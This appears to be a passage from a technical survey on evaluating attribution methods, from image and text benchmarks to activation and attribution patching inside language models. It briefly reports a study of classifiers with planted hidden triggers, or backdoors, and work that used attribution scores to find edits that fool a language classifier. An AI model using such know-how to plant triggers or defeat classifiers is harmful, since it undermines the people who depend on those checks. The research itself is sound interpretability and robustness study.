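Plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were almost perfect, because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the output. RISE did poorly because each random mask covers parts of several photographs, so irrelevant pixels receive some of the attribution. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated category.

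This test is easy for gradients, and it does not check the scores inside the connected photograph, so a map with random values there would still get a perfect result. When Rao and colleagues gave the network the whole grid as input, the gradient methods put positive scores on the wrong photographs almost as often as on the right one. Those maps are not necessarily wrong, because the network may use features from the other photographs, for example when two of them show similar dogs.

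In *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues tested all three families. They placed two small patches on an image of random noise and optimised the patches until the classifier responded in a chosen way. In one experiment, the second patch had no effect on the output being explained, whether or not the first was present. In another, either patch alone gave the same output as both together, as with the inputs to a logical OR.

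| Method | Credit for the patch with no effect (lower is better) | Correlation between the scores of the redundant patches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Fixed-area masks | 0.05 | −0.68 |

The masks were best at avoiding the patch with no effect, but they tended to pick only one of the two redundant patches. Khakzar and colleagues would prefer equal credit for both, though they warn that a method can credit both merely because it highlights everything. Picking one is correct for someone who wants a small sufficient set.

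The gradient did poorly partly because it measures only the effect of changing the patch slightly, which might alter the output even though removing the patch does not. The patches were also imperfect, since removing one that should have had no effect still changed the output by about 7% on average.

### Shortcuts planted in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted a rule in the training data and checked whether attributions revealed it. They inserted special tokens into copies of real texts and relabelled the copies according to the rule. In the simplest version, one token determines the label, while in another it does so only if a second special token is also present.

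The researchers confirmed that the models had learned the rule by testing them on texts where nothing else predicted the label. These models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The table shows what share of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time.

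| Method | BERT: short reviews, one token | BERT: long reviews, two tokens | LSTM: short reviews, one token | LSTM: long reviews, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The length of the gradient worked best on BERT but poorly on the LSTM when the rule involved two tokens. Gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. A developer who chose a method by testing it on one model could easily miss a shortcut in another.

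A method's settings mattered as much as its family. A token's gradient has one entry for each number in its embedding, and averaging those entries instead of taking the gradient's length reduced BERT's score from 0.99 to about 0.4. When the rule depended on the order of two tokens, Integrated Gradients found 71% of those tokens in short reviews with BERT's mask token as the baseline, but only 14% with the padding token. These figures come from a single training run per model. Bastings and colleagues also did not test any method that searches for a small set of tokens that can preserve the prediction.

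Sarpong and Commey value this protocol because it shows what the model relies on, which human annotations cannot show. They also cite ERASER, a collection of texts in which people have marked the evidence. Methods that do well on automatic tests often fail to find the words people marked, but the model may have relied on other words.

### Recent benchmarks with built-in answers

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tabular data from linear, sparse nonlinear and interacting functions, which makes it possible to calculate a true attribution for every row. It reports that its own gradient-based method put the least weight on noise features in every synthetic dataset. This is useful evidence about noise features, but it comes from the method's developers.

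A known function does not always have a single correct set of scores. For AND, (1, 1) describes the effect of removing each feature alone and (1/2, 1/2) divides the total between the features, so a benchmark has to choose one. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines true importance by intervening on the input, and so adopts the large-perturbation view. Features that the function ignores are a safer basis for comparison, because nearly every definition gives them a score of zero.

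### Disagreement and stability in practice

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the participating data scientists said they had encountered disagreement between methods in their daily work. For one film review, Bastings and colleagues found that the gradient's length ranked the token "eastwood" highest, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the model associated particular names with good reviews would not know what to conclude from these rankings.

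*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. That could make explanations easier to use, but it changes the model, and two methods that agree can both be wrong.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measure stability instead. They change something slightly, such as adding noise to the input, duplicating a feature, retraining the model or moving to the next time step, and calculate the average distance between the old and new explanations. Their index is

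reliability = 1 / (1 + average distance)

On recordings of brain activity with added noise, Integrated Gradients had an average distance of 0.997, which gives a reliability of 0.50. Random scores had a distance of 7.07 and a reliability of 0.12.

A constant explanation, which gives every input the same scores, has a perfect reliability of 1. In one comparison, gradient times input had a reliability over time of 0.21, but the features it selected explained 87% of the variance in a prediction task, while the constant explanation's features explained none. Sengupta and colleagues therefore call reliability necessary but not sufficient. Their own method also scores 1, because its distance is zero by construction.

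Even "necessary" may be too strong, because a faithful explanation should change if a retrained network relies on different evidence. A poor score on this kind of measure can reflect a weakness in the network rather than in the attribution method, as Kiourti and colleagues argue about earlier robustness tests.

### Whether attributions help people find faults

A faithful attribution may still not be useful. It shows only which parts of one input mattered, so it is little help in predicting how the model will behave on very different inputs. Engineers might find the same faults without it, by looking for what the test examples that the model gets wrong have in common.

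A 2023 experiment with planted faults gives this view some support. Researchers used image classifiers that responded to a hidden trigger, and compared the maps from 16 attribution methods with a map that marked only the trigger. Most methods usually came closer to it than a simple edge detector did, but only occlusion consistently came closer than a blank map. This measure is strict, because a map can help someone find the trigger without matching its exact shape, but even a map that marked one pixel of the trigger and nothing else would have come closer than the blank map.

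In one successful use of attribution, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) gave people attribution scores for the tokens in a text, which helped them find small edits that fooled a language classifier. The work took a lot of human effort, and the researchers concluded that it would be difficult to scale.

Earlier work on images also had successes. Bastings and colleagues cite medical classifiers whose heatmaps revealed that they used doctors' marks or tags on the images to predict disease. They also mention a classifier that recognised horses by a watermark and another that recognised aeroplanes by the border of the image. In such cases a map can suggest a cause that nobody had thought to look for among the test examples.

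These are individual successes, so they do not show how often attributions help or mislead. Measuring this would take trials in which specialists look for faults in deployed models with and without attributions. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations with domain experts on real tasks are still rare.

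## The same three choices for features inside language models

Researchers also attribute a language model's output to its activations, the numbers that each part of the network passes to later parts. These parts include neurons, attention heads (which move information between tokens) and the residual stream, a running total for each token to which every layer adds its results. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these entries respond to a single recognisable concept.

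To score any of these internal features, a researcher again has to decide how far to change it and how to judge the effect on the output.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching is a large-perturbation method that takes its baseline from a second prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses two prompts about John and Mary going to a store. The model should continue with "Mary" in the prompt where John gives someone the bag, and with "John" in the one where Mary gives it. The output to explain is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

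The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns it on the second, replacing one activation with its value from the first. If the output moves towards "Mary", that activation carries information about which name to choose. The test does not detect information that both prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

Researchers patch activations between prompts in both directions, and the results can differ. If either of two heads is enough for the answer "Mary", as in OR, copying one head's activation from the "Mary" prompt into the "John" prompt produces "Mary", but copying one from the "John" prompt into the "Mary" prompt changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, as in AND, the first patch changes nothing and the second removes the answer "Mary". The first direction therefore corresponds to testing for sufficient sets and the second to testing for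 contrastive sets, one component at a time.

Each patch needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching avoids these runs by estimating each effect from a gradient:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (gradient of the output with respect to the activation, at a)

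Here a is the activation in the run being altered and a′ is its value on the other prompt. Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input with a′ as the baseline instead of zero. It uses the response to a small perturbation to predict the effect of a large one.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every activation in the model from a total of two forward passes and one backward pass. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head individually at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda calculates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

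The estimates were decent for small components such as the output of one head, but bad for the whole residual stream. Nanda recommends the method for generating hypotheses, which can then be checked with real patches. Checking the highest estimates reveals components that only looked important, but misses important components whose estimates are close to zero.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

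Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses, one of which is saturation in attention. An attention head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from the others, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights. Suppose a token's score is 6 points above that of its only rival, which gives it a weight of 0.998. Swapping in the key from the other prompt puts its score 2 points below the rival's and lowers its weight to 0.119, a fall of 0.88. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the fall is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

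To fix this, they calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all keys and queries together takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 0.001, a hundred times too small. To catch these cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. When they block the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate from that pass rises to 1.00, so the component no longer looks unimportant.

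They tested the method on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Even without the fixes, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than the other shortcuts they tried. The attention fix accounted for most of the further improvement in their example with attention components. Blocking layers helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tended to be specific to one pair of prompts.

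### Errors from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to how the network downstream of the patched component responds. They first tried to predict the error from the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. But the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and their correlation was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected.

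They therefore add a term for the curvature of the whole network:

corrected effect = gradient · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

where δ is the change a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. A program can compute the product Hδ without building H, at about three times the cost of an ordinary backward pass. But unlike attribution patching, this correction needs a separate calculation for each component.

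For large changes, they divide δ into equal steps and apply the formula at each one. The earlier example shows why if we treat the attention weight as the output. The weight actually falls by 0.88. The gradient estimates a fall of 0.02, and a single correction raises this to 0.10, while four corrected steps give 0.95.

The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task resembles the John and Mary example, and in the fact task, the model has to complete a known fact.

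| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, fact | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction worked well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and doubled the error. On the fact tasks, most of the error remained even after five steps. The method would give the exact effect with enough steps, so the output probably changes too abruptly between a and a′ for five steps to capture accurately.

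Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to warn that an estimate may be unreliable. Their reliability score divides the size of this term by the size of the original estimate. In GPT-2, head L4H11 ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its score was 1.32, far above their threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 89% of the components whose error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

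*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes another approach, *relevance patching*, which keeps the formula for attribution patching but changes the backward pass, computing the gradient with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. Zhang and Wang left both this method and Kramár and colleagues' corrected version out of their comparison because these methods score components of a different size, so the results don't show which repair is best.

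### Optimal ablation

A second prompt that differs only in the relevant detail can be hard to write. Without one, researchers usually replace an activation with zero, its average, or its value on a random prompt. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argue that these replacements can harm the model's performance in two ways. The replacements delete information about the prompt, and the effect of that deletion is what researchers want to measure. They can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

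Suppose a head outputs 5 on every prompt in a task. This output carries no information about which prompt the model was given, but replacing it with zero may still disrupt later layers that always receive a 5.

Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the output with the activation set to a and the original output

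The average is over prompts from one task, and gradient descent finds the value. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage, because the damage from a random replacement is the average damage from different constants, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best of them.

This method combines the large-perturbation and output-sensitivity approaches. It removes the activation's own value completely, as a large-perturbation method does, but searches for the replacement that changes the output least. Unlike most output-sensitivity methods, it sets no tolerance, and it scores the activation by how much the output still changes with that replacement.

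Li and Janson measured this damage for the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small on the name task. (An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) For the median component, it was 11.1% of the damage from using zero, 33.0% of that from using the average, and 17.7% of that from using a random prompt's value. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage measured with the older replacements.

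The choice of replacement also affects which circuits look good. A circuit is a small part of the network that can perform a task with everything else ablated. Researchers had traced one by hand for the name task. With the older replacements, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the hand-traced one. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss, so the hand-traced circuit looked much closer to the best possible.

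In another experiment, they hid the subject of a known fact from GPT-2 XL and restored parts of the network to see which recovered the answer. When they hid the subject with noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability. When they used an optimal constant instead, the effect was stronger and confined to fewer layers. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average.

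The head that always outputs 5 gets a score of zero because its optimal replacement is also 5, even if the model would fail without the head. That score is right for finding where the model keeps information about a particular prompt, but not for deciding whether to delete the head. When applied to a circuit, the method also fits a constant for each ablated component. These constants carry no information about individual prompts, but they can help the circuit by putting the rest of the network in its usual state for the task.

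### Activation plateaus

A large change to an activation may also have almost no effect. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small in random directions. The output hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector instead of an activation produced by real text, the output began to change immediately.

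Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. For one pair of prompts, a sentence about a house that broke off after "was very" or "was in", the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. For sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily. The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training. The researchers saw similar results in several model families, though not in Gemma.

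In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the flat regions, or plateaus, in GPT-2 Large to the MLP blocks. The plateaus disappeared when they held the outputs of these blocks fixed, while fixing the attention outputs made little difference. The MLP outputs changed slowly on the plateaus and much faster at the boundary between them.

A gradient at a real activation therefore tends to describe the plateau around it, not the region beyond it. This is saturation on a larger scale. It fits Nanda's observation about size, because replacing one head's output often leaves the activation on the same plateau, while replacing the whole residual stream can move it to another. Abrupt boundaries between plateaus could also explain the errors that remained on the fact tasks after five corrected steps.

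### Sensitive directions

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding that removing a sparse-autoencoder feature affects a model much more than doubling it. The two changes have the same size and opposite directions, so a linear approximation would predict effects of equal size.

Heimersheim and Mendel reported that the output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real activation than towards a random one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from one activation to another also subtracts the original activation, and that subtraction alone has a large effect on the output. The difference almost disappeared when they used directions that did not include the subtraction. Sparse autoencoder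 features affected the output more than uniformly random directions did, but not always more than random directions with the same statistics as real activations.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use a stricter test. They measure the smallest rotation that pushes the change in a late layer past a threshold, which makes this an output-sensitivity method. They do this for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two, and fit the rule

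uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

where u and v are the amounts of change along the two directions, each as a fraction of the amount that would reach the threshold alone. If p is 2, an equal mixture reaches the threshold at the same total length as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture has to go further, so the model is especially sensitive to the two pure directions.

Some of the directions, called concept directions here, came from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For these, p averaged 2.42 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 2.28 for sparse-autoencoder features and 2.03 for random directions. Concept directions also gave values above 2 in five other models. The effect is consistent but small. At the median p for concept directions, 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions has to go only about 5% further than a single direction.

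Gradients at the starting point can only describe an elliptical boundary, with p = 2, so detecting this sensitivity requires larger changes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the sensitivity as a sign that the model suppresses noise while preserving meaningful features, but they acknowledge that plateaus may have another cause. Their preliminary searches for new features, which looked for high values of p, also found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

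### SHAP scores for sparse-autoencoder features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether Shapley-based scores predict the effects of changing internal features. They trained two small classifiers to recognise positive and negative film reviews from the sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 Small, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 (a technique called steering) and measured the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful".

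| Classifier explained | Correlation with the size of the steering effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects, but neither correlation with direction was statistically distinguishable from zero. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for the small neural network. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they predict an intervention's effects.

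The test result is evidence against using an explanation of the classifier as an explanation of the language model. It does not show that SHAP described the classifiers badly. A classifier can use a feature that does not affect GPT-2's next-word prediction, and SHAP should give that feature a high score.

Averaging probably also hid the direction of the effects. For a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value, so positive and negative scores largely cancel over many reviews. The classifier's raw weights, which don't cancel this way, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed features from individual sentences, scores for the same sentence also predicted direction better than averaged scores did, but the correlation was only 0.14 among active features.

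They also edited sentences to add or delete a sentiment and checked whether the scores identified the features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods reached 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions. Deleting a word leaves its feature inactive, and an inactive feature usually gets a score close to zero because its average is also low.

### Whether gradients are close enough

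Practitioners disagree about how much these errors matter. Some find that gradient attributions, especially Integrated Gradients, nearly match the effects of removing each component, and think their speed is a good reason to use them. Critics say that gradients fail predictably when a softmax is saturated. Saturation often occurs where a network has learned to do something reliably, so a gradient may miss some of the most important structure. The critics concede that they don't know how common this is in current language models. Others think that the scores are accurate enough and that interpreting them is harder.

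The evidence supports using gradients to rank components more than to measure their effects. On the fact task in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.72 between attribution patching and real patching, but the average error for the top five components was 52%. On the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads. However, the rank correlation was only 0.35 in Pythia-410M. Integrated Gradients can reduce the errors, but Zhang and Wang estimate that computing it separately for each head in a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

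Good results on one model may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in models that control robots from images and instructions. For one model, π0.5, the correlation between their results was 0.089, which is not statistically significant. For changes to directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the real effect was negative.

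A few real patches can show whether the estimates are reliable for a particular task and can improve them. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, calculate the median error, and add it to the estimates for the components they did not patch. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates.

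Errors also recur across prompts for the same task. Learning each component's usual error from a set of measured prompts reduced the error in average effects on fact completion by 75% to 79%, without patching the new prompts. The initial measurements are projected to save as much computation as they required within a few thousand prompts.
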